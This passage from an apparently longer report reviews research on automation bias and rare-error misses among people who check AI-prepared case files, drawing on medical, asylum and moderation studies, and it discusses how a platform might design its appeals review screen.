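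Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and left the dangerous part in place. A platform would be mistaken to count edits to case files as evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can improve the wording of a summary without opening the video.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention workload and the tendency to accept an answer that fits one's first impression. The experiment did not separate these explanations. Every participant worked from AI drafts, so the results also do not show how many errors the physicians would have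 made writing their own replies.

Still, the study suggests that the illustrative example, if anything, overstated how many errors reviewers catch. In the example, reviewers caught 40% of the errors they could have detected by opening a source. The physicians caught about a third, even though they were experts judging questions in their own field.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In that experiment, errors affected four drafts in 18 (22%). A good appeals agent should mislead far less often, but research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss each error when errors are rare.

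*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target in a series of displays. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn.

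The main cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people demand before they say "yes". Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple and lowered the share from the blue half from 50% to 10%. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right called fewer ambiguous dots blue, though their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, and people who notice this become more cautious about answering "blue".

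When blue dots became rare, participants who received no feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, while those who received feedback called fewer of them blue. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had already found the same effect without feedback for threatening faces and unethical requests. When unethical requests became rare, people began to object to innocuous ones.

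Whether reviewers become more cautious about objecting or more suspicious of the agent's files depends partly on what they learn about their own decisions. A reviewer who overrides a file and then hears from a quality checker that the agent was right has had the kind of feedback that makes people more cautious about objecting. A reviewer who never gets feedback might become more suspicious of sound files over time.

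But people may not need feedback to become cautious about flagging errors if they already know that errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells and received no feedback during the main part. The students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and on average they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Appeals reviewers presumably know that the agent is usually right, so they are in much the same position.

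A majority vote made things worse in that condition. Groups of seven missed more cancerous cells than the average individual did, and the mathematics explains why. If three people independently catch an error with probability *p*, the probability that at least two of them catch it is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

A majority of three reviewers is less likely to catch an error than a single reviewer whenever *p*, the single reviewer's chance of catching it, is between 0 and 0.5. For the missing evidence in the illustrative example, where *p* is 10%, a majority of three would catch only 2.8% of errors. If one objection were enough to reopen the case, the three reviewers would catch 27%, but they would also raise more false alarms.

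It is unclear how far these findings apply to reading case files. People searching for cells or dots knew what their target looked like, whereas a reviewer is looking for any flaw in a page of prose. The older vigilance research is even less comparable, because its participants watched for signals that quickly disappeared. A case file stays in view until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes of screening images. The effect also does not appear in some tasks. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

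The closest evidence from text suggests that people miss more problems when problems are rare. When people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, cyberattacks succeeded significantly more often at a rate of 1% than at higher rates. Reviewers are probably also more likely to overlook a misleading case file when such files are rare, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from studies that used pictures of dots or cells.

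Even a strong effect would not make a more accurate agent worse overall. If Wolfe and colleagues' rates applied to appeals, reviewers would miss 16 misleading files when 100 of every 1,000 were misleading, but only 3 when 10 were. Each misleading file would, however, be nearly twice as likely to get through in the second case. The users behind those three files would be the least likely to get a correction, and the platform's good average might make it harder for them to persuade anyone that something had gone wrong.

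### When people and models find the same cases hard

A human check is most valuable on the cases the agent tends to get wrong, but it is least reliable on those cases if people struggle with them too.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared 1,854 US adults with six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The models judged the same pairs. Davidson varied the difficulty by changing the slurs in the posts. The choice is easy when one post is racist and the other is harmless, but when both contain the same slur, the reader has to weigh the topic, the author and the replies.

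When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. The correlation between human time and model effort was weak for single decisions, at 0.15 to 0.19, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 once Davidson averaged the decisions by combination of slurs. People and models therefore spend more effort on the same kinds of cases, but one person's time on one pair is not very informative.

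The models and people also disagreed more often on the difficult pairs. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned least, it agreed with the person 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth where it reasoned most, agreement fell to between 51% and 63%, when chance would give 50% with two options. The pairs had no correct answers and each had only one human judge, so we can't tell who was wrong when they disagreed. Davidson's results therefore show that models and people found the same pairs difficult, but not that they made the same errors.

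A human check is weaker when people and models find the same cases hard, even if they never make a mistake for the same reason. Suppose there are 1,000 appeals, 800 easy and 200 hard. The agent and the reviewer are each wrong on 5% of the easy appeals and 40% of the hard ones, and the reviewer decides without seeing the agent's answer.

The agent makes 120 errors, 40 on easy appeals and 80 on hard ones. The reviewer repeats 34 of them, 2 on easy appeals and 32 on hard ones. That is more than twice the roughly 14 a manager might expect from the reviewer's overall error rate, which is 12%, the same as the agent's. Real reviewers read the agent's file first, which could lead them to repeat even more of the agent's errors.

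Agreement on hard pairs was low, so people who chose for themselves were clearly not reproducing the models' answers. That is encouraging, but less so if their own answers were close to guesses. A reviewer who changes the outcome of a hard appeal has added an independent opinion, and whether it is better than the agent's depends on what the reviewer knows that the agent did not.

### What a person can add

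*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines what human readers noticed and models missed. The task was to decide from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in six reviews of software engineering research, so each reader applied written criteria to a short text, as a moderator does.

In a review about women in open-source software, one model accepted a study of diabetes management because the abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. Moderation software makes a similar mistake when it removes a football comment because it contains the word "bury". The human readers kept papers about people losing interest in open-source projects, but models rejected them because the abstracts never used words such as "contribution" or "participation".

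Mäntylä and colleagues attributed only 5 of 108 disagreements to human error, but this count is biased in the humans' favor because their decisions were the standard for judging the models. The models were inexpensive ones from 2025, and stronger models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The human advantage in reading context is therefore likely to shrink, and a platform should measure it on its own appeals before relying on it.

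Local knowledge may remain an advantage for longer, at least where little of it is on the public web. A reviewer from the supporter's town might know that fans of both clubs have promised to "bury" each other for thirty years. But only some reviewers have it. The two graduate students who judged Korean comments in translation were right only slightly more than half the time, and a reviewer in another country may know less about the rivalry than the agent does.

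The same goes for irony. Suppose the rival club's striker replies to the supporter's comment with "Bring flowers". A reader who knows the sport sees two people joking, while someone who doesn't might see a threat and an acknowledgement of it. Users often say they were joking, and some are lying, so the reviewer has to judge whether this joke is plausible from this person in this thread.

Contacting the user can supply evidence that the file lacks. If a reviewer asked the shopkeeper "Do you have a picture of the letter?", she could point to yesterday's photograph. An agent could send the same question, but the reviewer adds a second chance to notice that something is missing and has the authority to hold the decision until the answer arrives. The 10% catch rate for missing evidence in the illustrative example would look low on a platform that let reviewers ask and wait for an answer, and high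 on one that gave them two minutes and no way to contact the user.

A reviewer can also doubt the rule. Suppose a second shopkeeper posts a photograph of the same letter without explanation because she is too frightened to comment on it. The policy allows people to quote threats to report or condemn them, and she has not explicitly done either. An agent that compares the post with the policy could correctly find that no exception applies. A reviewer may agree and still think the policy's writers didn't mean to silence the person receiving the threats. The reviewer can't rewrite the policy, but can send the case to the people who can, provided the review screen offers an option other than "confirm" and "restore".

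## Evidence on automation bias with AI advice and summaries

A reviewer may know that rival football fans have promised to "bury" each other for thirty years and still confirm the removal of the supporter's comment, because the case file made it look like an obvious threat. Experiments in medicine, online shopping, web search and the reporting of illegal content have measured how much AI output sways people. Most tested recommendations, but a smaller number tested summaries without a recommendation.

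### Why people accept wrong output

Limited attention partly explains automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they already have. Van Zyl (2026) reports in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that time pressure seems to make this worse.

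A run of correct outputs also builds trust. A reviewer who opens fifty threads and finds nothing wrong learns that opening threads is a waste of time, and this lesson is hard to unlearn because it is right for most files.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. A reviewer can compare the shopkeeper's 40-second video with its summary in about a minute, but checking the statement "the thread contains no relevant context" could require reading three hundred comments.

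Fluent wording may add to the problem, because a well-written paragraph can sound more certain than its evidence warrants. Sánchez (2026) considers this plausible in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, but found no study that tested it directly.

Responsibility can also become diffuse, because the agent only prepared the case, the reviewer only confirmed what the file showed, and somebody else wrote the policy. The registration of a trial with physicians, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists diffuse responsibility among the likely causes of automation bias. The trial did not test it separately, so it is still a hypothesis.

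All of these causes can also apply to advice from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A junior colleague's case file could therefore mislead a reviewer too, but a colleague prepares a few dozen files a day, while an agent can repeat the same slant in thousands.

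### When following the system is reasonable

A reviewer who agrees with an accurate agent nearly all the time isn't necessarily biased. Let *a* be the share of case files that lean towards the right outcome. Suppose that a reviewer who checks every file corrects a share *d* of the misleading ones but mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the sound ones. Checking leads to fewer wrong decisions than simply following the file only if

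$$(1-a)\,d > a\,f$$

If an agent prepares 1,000 appeals and is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the misleading files fixes 18 of the 30 errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 970 sound files, that adds about 19 errors, so the review does not reduce the total number of errors. If the reviewer wrongly overturns only 0.5% of them, that adds about 5 errors, and the review removes about 13 overall.

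Reliance becomes automation bias when a reviewer trusts the system more than its record and the available evidence justify, for example by relying on the agent's 97% overall average when the case involves a dialect it transcribes badly.

To measure automation bias, an experiment should compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. Many studies instead compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive correct advice. If correct advice helps, this comparison overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because the difference also includes the benefit of correct advice.

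### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the screen showed a category that supposedly came from an AI system. It was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

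Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a smaller test with 20 radiology residents. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented cases instead of viewing images. Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, which was either sound or off by at least 33 percentage points. The residents then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

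| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: 10 early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: 10 advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

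The large drops in the first three rows overstate what would happen in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, its 30% error rate in the main set was far above that of real systems, and no patient depended on the readings. The study also didn't measure how accurately the radiologists read without a suggestion. If the inexperienced ones would have been right 60% of the time alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points rather than 60.

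The two experiments gave different results on how much experience protects people. The radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still lost 37 points, while residents with far less experience lost almost nothing. One possible reason is that the residents' written cases spelled out the findings, so a trained reader could compare the risk estimate with them in seconds. A mammogram leaves more room for doubt about what is there.

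The early-stage residents were slightly less confident in the wrong estimates than in the right ones, with median ratings of 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Advanced residents rated the wrong estimates at 1. The share of early-stage residents who recommended the right next step still fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate made a cancer look harmless.

In a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. With so few readers, differences between individuals could explain much of the gap between the groups.

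In another experiment, the AI failed to mark some cancers, which is the nearest medical equivalent of a case file that leaves out the match announcement. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI, according to Sánchez. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI prompts.

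This study is small and deliberately included a high share of AI errors, but it is directly relevant to missing evidence. The cancers were visible on the screen, and the readers would have found more of them without the AI, so they evidently took the absence of a mark to mean there was nothing to see. Similarly, a reviewer without a case file might have noticed the match announcement while scrolling past it.

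### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

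Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the advice in the second group was sound, so the effect on the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger than these average differences.

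Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the participants chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to prevent the harm. It had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show that training doesn't help, though it is sometimes read that way. Similarly, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

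In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as it listened to some of the consultations, and in the others it produced suggestions that the physician could not see. This design separates deference to the AI from mistakes that the physician and the AI made independently.

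When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. More than two thirds of the apparent deference might therefore have occurred anyway, because physicians and the software can reach the same wrong answer independently. The remaining 17 percentage points may be an effect of the AI, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

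A platform that counts how often reviewers agree with misleading case files would overestimate the files' effect in the same way. Some reviewers would have misread the shopkeeper's transcript even without the agent's case file. To measure the file's effect, the platform also needs decisions on the same appeals from people who never saw the file.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of patients' heart traces that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

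### Summaries that sway without recommending

Even a case file that suggests no outcome contains a summary, and language models often add a slant when they summarise. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often news summaries frame events through selective emphasis and omission. Across 27 models, the summaries often showed more framing than human-written ones, especially on science and public health. An agent told only to "summarise this thread" may therefore produce a slanted summary.

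Slanted summaries shift readers' attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary moved readers' attitudes in the direction of the slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with people who saw no summary. Summaries stressing harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, but the corresponding effects of summaries stressing benefits were too small to distinguish from chance. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than the same text halfway down.

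A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation matters most in borderline cases. Suppose reviewers' impressions of how threatening a post is follow a bell curve, and half of them would remove the post. A summary that shifts every impression by 0.25 standard deviations towards "threat" would raise that share to about 60%, and an equal shift the other way would lower it to about 40%. For a clear case that only 2% would remove, the same shift towards "threat" would raise the share to about 4%. If moderators respond as these readers did, a slanted summary would change perhaps a tenth of the closest decisions and few of the easy ones.

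Reading the source afterwards can undo some of this. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) asked 278 people about four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product at each stage. For some products, the study reversed the summary's content, so that a "fast" autofocus became a slow one.

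Whatever people saw first anchored their opinion. Reviews read second could still change it, but a summary could not overturn an impression formed from the reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people generally sided with the reviews.

This is fairly encouraging for appeals in which reviewers open the video after reading the case file, because seeing the material directly seems to correct the impression left by a summary. It doesn't help when reviewers read only the summary, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in a search engine are less likely to click on the links below it. The stronger effect of negative summaries is also a concern, because a case file about a removed post is likely to begin with what was wrong with the post.

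Participants said the reviews had helped them more than the summary, and they often underestimated the summary's influence. A platform therefore can't rely on reviewers' own accounts to find out whether its case files sway them.

A summary of a comment thread can also mislead. Wang and colleagues describe research by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led readers to see polarised threads as balanced. Readers conformed more to the majority when the display gave the percentage of commenters who agreed. If forty people under the football comment treat it as a joke and two call it a threat, the sentence "commenters disagreed about its meaning" is true but misleading, while "95% of commenters saw a joke" could lead the reviewer to go by the majority view instead of reading the comment.

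### AI summaries in British asylum cases

The British government has tested something close to a case file on real asylum decisions. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The model makes no recommendation. In two eight-week trials in 2024, caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than colleagues without them, which implies about 49 minutes rather than 72.

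Specialists checked every summary before any caseworker received it, and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore provides some evidence of how often the model made mistakes, but none of how often caseworkers would have caught them.

The Home Office found no sign that summaries changed the quality of decisions. Quality assessors examined a sample of decisions, and similar shares passed with and without summaries. But participants logged only 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. A comparison of that size could easily miss an effect on one case in twenty, particularly after the faulty summaries had been removed.

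Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it. Only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Some complained that it didn't show where in the transcript a statement came from, which reduced the time they saved. The designers had left these references out to keep the trial simple.

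None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. They may be right, but Wang and colleagues found that people underestimate the effect of summaries, so the caseworkers' answers are weak evidence that the summaries had no influence.

The summary tool went into regular use in April 2026. Alex Norris, the responsible minister, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). It is unclear how that duty fits with cutting reading time by a third. A good summary can help someone read a long transcript faster, or it can lead them to skim. The Home Office used caseworkers' own logs to measure how long they spent reading, but did not measure how closely they read.

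Critics object to the summaries themselves. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that a model can add errors and misinterpretations when it summarises interviews with people whose first language isn't English. According to a legal opinion reported by the immigration law site EIN, the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of only organising existing material. An appeals agent also creates new text when it writes "the user claims it was a warning", and someone has to check that sentence. It would only be organising the evidence if it listed links to the shopkeeper's video, her appeal and the rule.

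### Experiments on moderation tasks

The closest evidence from moderation concerns the start of the process, when users report illegal content. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 450 people in Germany viewed a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the provision of German law that each illegal post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

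| Form of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

A wrong suggestion was associated with a loss of about 41 points, similar to the losses among less experienced medical readers. The arguments for and against led to a loss of only 8 points, which could be partly due to chance. In those trials, the wrong provision had the stronger supporting arguments, so the material favored it without recommending it. An appeals file with no suggested outcome could mislead in the same way, though this evidence suggests it would do so far less than an explicit recommendation.

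Plausible mistakes were the most harmful. People often rejected a provision unrelated to the post, but they were much more likely to accept a wrong one that was closely related, such as the law on incitement for a post that was actually hate speech. In an appeal, a file that wrongly cites the rule on threats for the shopkeeper's video is therefore more dangerous than one that wrongly cites the rule on spam.

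Participants also had to explain their choice in writing. Trained coders rated the quality of these explanations and found no reliable difference between the three groups, and no reliable decline when the AI was wrong. So people who were more often wrong about the law still wrote explanations of about the same quality. A platform that audits its reviewers by reading their reasons could miss decisions in which they followed a misleading case file.

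The participants were ordinary users paid a few pounds, not trained moderators with a quota. None of the experiments described so far gave agent-prepared case files to working appeals reviewers, and none randomly assigned a platform's real appeals to review with or without such a file. A large platform could run such an experiment in a week and may have done so privately. The live seller-appeals system that Du and colleagues studied comes closest, but its 97% agreement with human decisions could reflect accurate proposals rather than automation bias.

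### Where people resist the advice or gain from it

People also reject good advice. A joint statement by radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, describes "algorithmic aversion" as the opposite of automation bias. People tend to give any advice, not just advice from AI, too little weight compared with their own first opinion.

Physicians may have rejected good AI advice in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 participants. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the model alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test why they scored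 lower than the model. If appeals reviewers overruled a good agent when it was correct, human review would make decisions less accurate.

Some people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested it in experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. They found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The pattern did not reappear among civil servants, but the researchers tested them soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually alert to the problem.

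Selective adherence in appeals would harm some groups of users more than others. A reviewer who expects threats from users with foreign names might accept the agent's recommendation to confirm removal for those users but check the file carefully for everyone else. The overall override rate could look acceptable even if reviewers scrutinized the cases against one group much less.

In other settings, AI assistance improves decisions. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. The paper's affiliations include the tool's maker, and the physicians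 without AI had no other reference material, which probably inflates the benefit.

Liu and colleagues cite a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect support made people less accurate than they were without AI. Experts may gain less from AI support than beginners, according to a review of 45 studies summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), though the findings of those studies conflict.

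Whether a strong recommendation is worth its risks therefore depends on how often it is right. In the experiment on reporting illegal content, a single suggestion did better when the AI was right, and the balanced arguments did better when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the single suggestion leads to more correct choices overall when

$$0.867a+0.46(1-a) > 0.82a+0.74(1-a)$$

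which holds when *a* is above about 86%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people with a single suggestion would choose correctly in 84.7% of cases and people with balanced arguments in 81.6%. This is rough, because the advantage of the single suggestion when the AI was right could itself be chance. But it shows how a platform with an accurate agent might reasonably accept some automation bias in exchange for better decisions on average, at the expense of the users whose files are wrong.

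### How far the findings apply to appeals

Appeals reviewers will very likely follow some misleading case files and wrongly decide appeals they would have decided correctly alone. Automation bias appears in many tasks, among experts as well as beginners, so moderation is unlikely to be an exception. The size of the effect in moderation is much less certain.

Expertise could increase or reduce automation bias. In an appeal, the relevant expertise is knowledge of the language, the place and the current policy. A German-speaking reviewer who handles threats every day may be as good at resisting a bad case file on the shopkeeper's video as the advanced residents were at resisting bad risk estimates. The same reviewer deciding an appeal about a Korean comment in translation is closer to the beginners, however many years they have worked as a moderator.

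Most of the experiments were less rushed than moderation. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and people reporting illegal posts took between three and four minutes. A reviewer with a quota may have less. If time pressure strengthens automation bias, the experiments could underestimate it for reviewers with a busy queue. But the decisive evidence in an appeal is often short, and watching a woman read out a letter takes less time than diagnosing a patient from a written history.

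Sánchez's explanation for the mixed results in medicine fits appeals well, though nobody has tested it. AI seems to help most when it points at something the user can quickly inspect, such as a spot on a mammogram, and less when it gives a conclusion that takes as much reasoning to check as to reach. In an appeal, a reviewer could quickly check the statement "At 0:27 she tells recipients to go to the police", but would have to reason through the entire judgment that "the post is a credible threat".

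The right answer is also less clear in appeals. The experiments scored people against a known answer, such as whether a patient had cancer, that didn't depend on what the participant decided. Whether the frightened shopkeeper's uncommented photograph of the letter breaks the rule depends on how one reads the rule. This ambiguity makes it easier for a slanted file to sway reviewers and harder to detect that it has. If careful reviewers would split evenly on a post, but the file leads nearly all of them to confirm its removal, the agent has in practice settled the question, even though no single decision looks like a mistake.

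An appeal includes an objection from the person affected, which none of these experiments did. No patient told the physicians in Pakistan that the recommendation was wrong. The shopkeeper's objection gives the reviewer a reason to look again at the point in dispute. This could weaken automation bias considerably, provided that the reviewer reads her own words and not a paraphrase. It will work less well for users who can't explain themselves, or for reviewers who have already read "it was only a joke" many times that week.

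The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are far weaker than current ones. This matters less for the results on wrong advice, because in several of the experiments the researchers wrote or planted the errors themselves, and people's response to a convincing mistake probably doesn't depend much on which model made it. In a trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers also planted the errors.

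A stronger agent will rarely confuse a football match with a death threat, so more of its remaining errors will be plausible ones, the kind that misled people most when they reported illegal posts. Its errors will also be rarer, which probably makes each one easier to miss. Overriding the agent also becomes riskier. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the misleading files still does more harm than good if they wrongly overturn more than about 0.6% of the sound ones.

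## Arranging the review step to limit over-reliance

A good review step helps reviewers catch misleading case files without making them distrust sound ones. The platform chooses what the screen shows and in what order, how long reviewers have, and what they may do when they disagree with the file. Researchers have tested few of these choices on moderation and apparently none on real appeals, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks. The extra reviewer time is easier to estimate. On a platform with 10,000 appeals a day, adding one minute to each review takes about 167 more reviewer-hours a day, or the work of about 24 people at seven hours each.

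### The post and the user's statement first

If the reviewer opens the case file first, they watch the shopkeeper's video already expecting a threat. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes two biases that may affect the reviewer here. People rely too heavily on an initial reference point, even an irrelevant one, and they give extra weight to whatever they read first or last. Showing the original material first uses these biases to give that material more weight. In Wang and colleagues' product experiment, a summary could not overturn an impression people had already formed from the full reviews.

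The screen would therefore show the video, its caption and the surrounding thread first, then the shopkeeper's appeal in her own words. It would hide the removal label and its confidence score until later. The thread has to be there from the start because the football supporter's comment looks like a threat without it, and that wrong impression would anchor the reviewer. The user's statement can also anchor the reviewer, which is a reason to show it after the post, but not much later, since it may be the only place where the reviewer learns what to look for.

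Reviewing the original content takes longer than reading a summary, and some of that content is horrific. *Strengthening Trust* (Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues, 2025), a code of conduct from a Berlin research institute, recommends blurred previews and a way to stop a preview immediately. With these, a reviewer could still see the original before the summary without facing the worst of it unprepared.

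### A provisional judgement before the summary

The reviewer could record a first view, such as "restore", "keep down" or "can't tell yet", before the agent's summary appears. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people think for themselves. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues made cognitive forcing well known in research on AI advice. Forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Reviewers who make hundreds of decisions a day will look for ways around a step they dislike, perhaps by clicking "can't tell yet" every time.

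Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes that, in one-off decisions, withholding the AI's answer or having people commit to their own first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking.

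*Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing people to engage with the material can make automation bias worse. The study had people read the material first, highlight passages or form their own view, and an appeals screen might use much the same steps. This may be because people who have completed a required step feel they have done their checking. The paper also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop responding to prompts when there are too many.

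Reviewers can also anchor on their own first judgement. Suppose that in every 1,000 appeals, judging before reading the file prevents 10 errors caused by misleading files, but leads reviewers to keep a wrong first impression in 2% of the 950 cases where the file is sound. The step would then add 19 errors, nine more than it prevents. The "can't tell yet" option should reduce this risk. So should a short note of the question that would settle the appeal, such as "whose words are these?", because the reviewer then reads the file to answer that question rather than to defend a position.

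At 15 seconds per appeal, the step would take about 42 hours of reviewers' time a day. It is probably worth trying on borderline cases, but the evidence is too weak to justify requiring it for every appeal without a trial.

### Evidence without a suggested outcome

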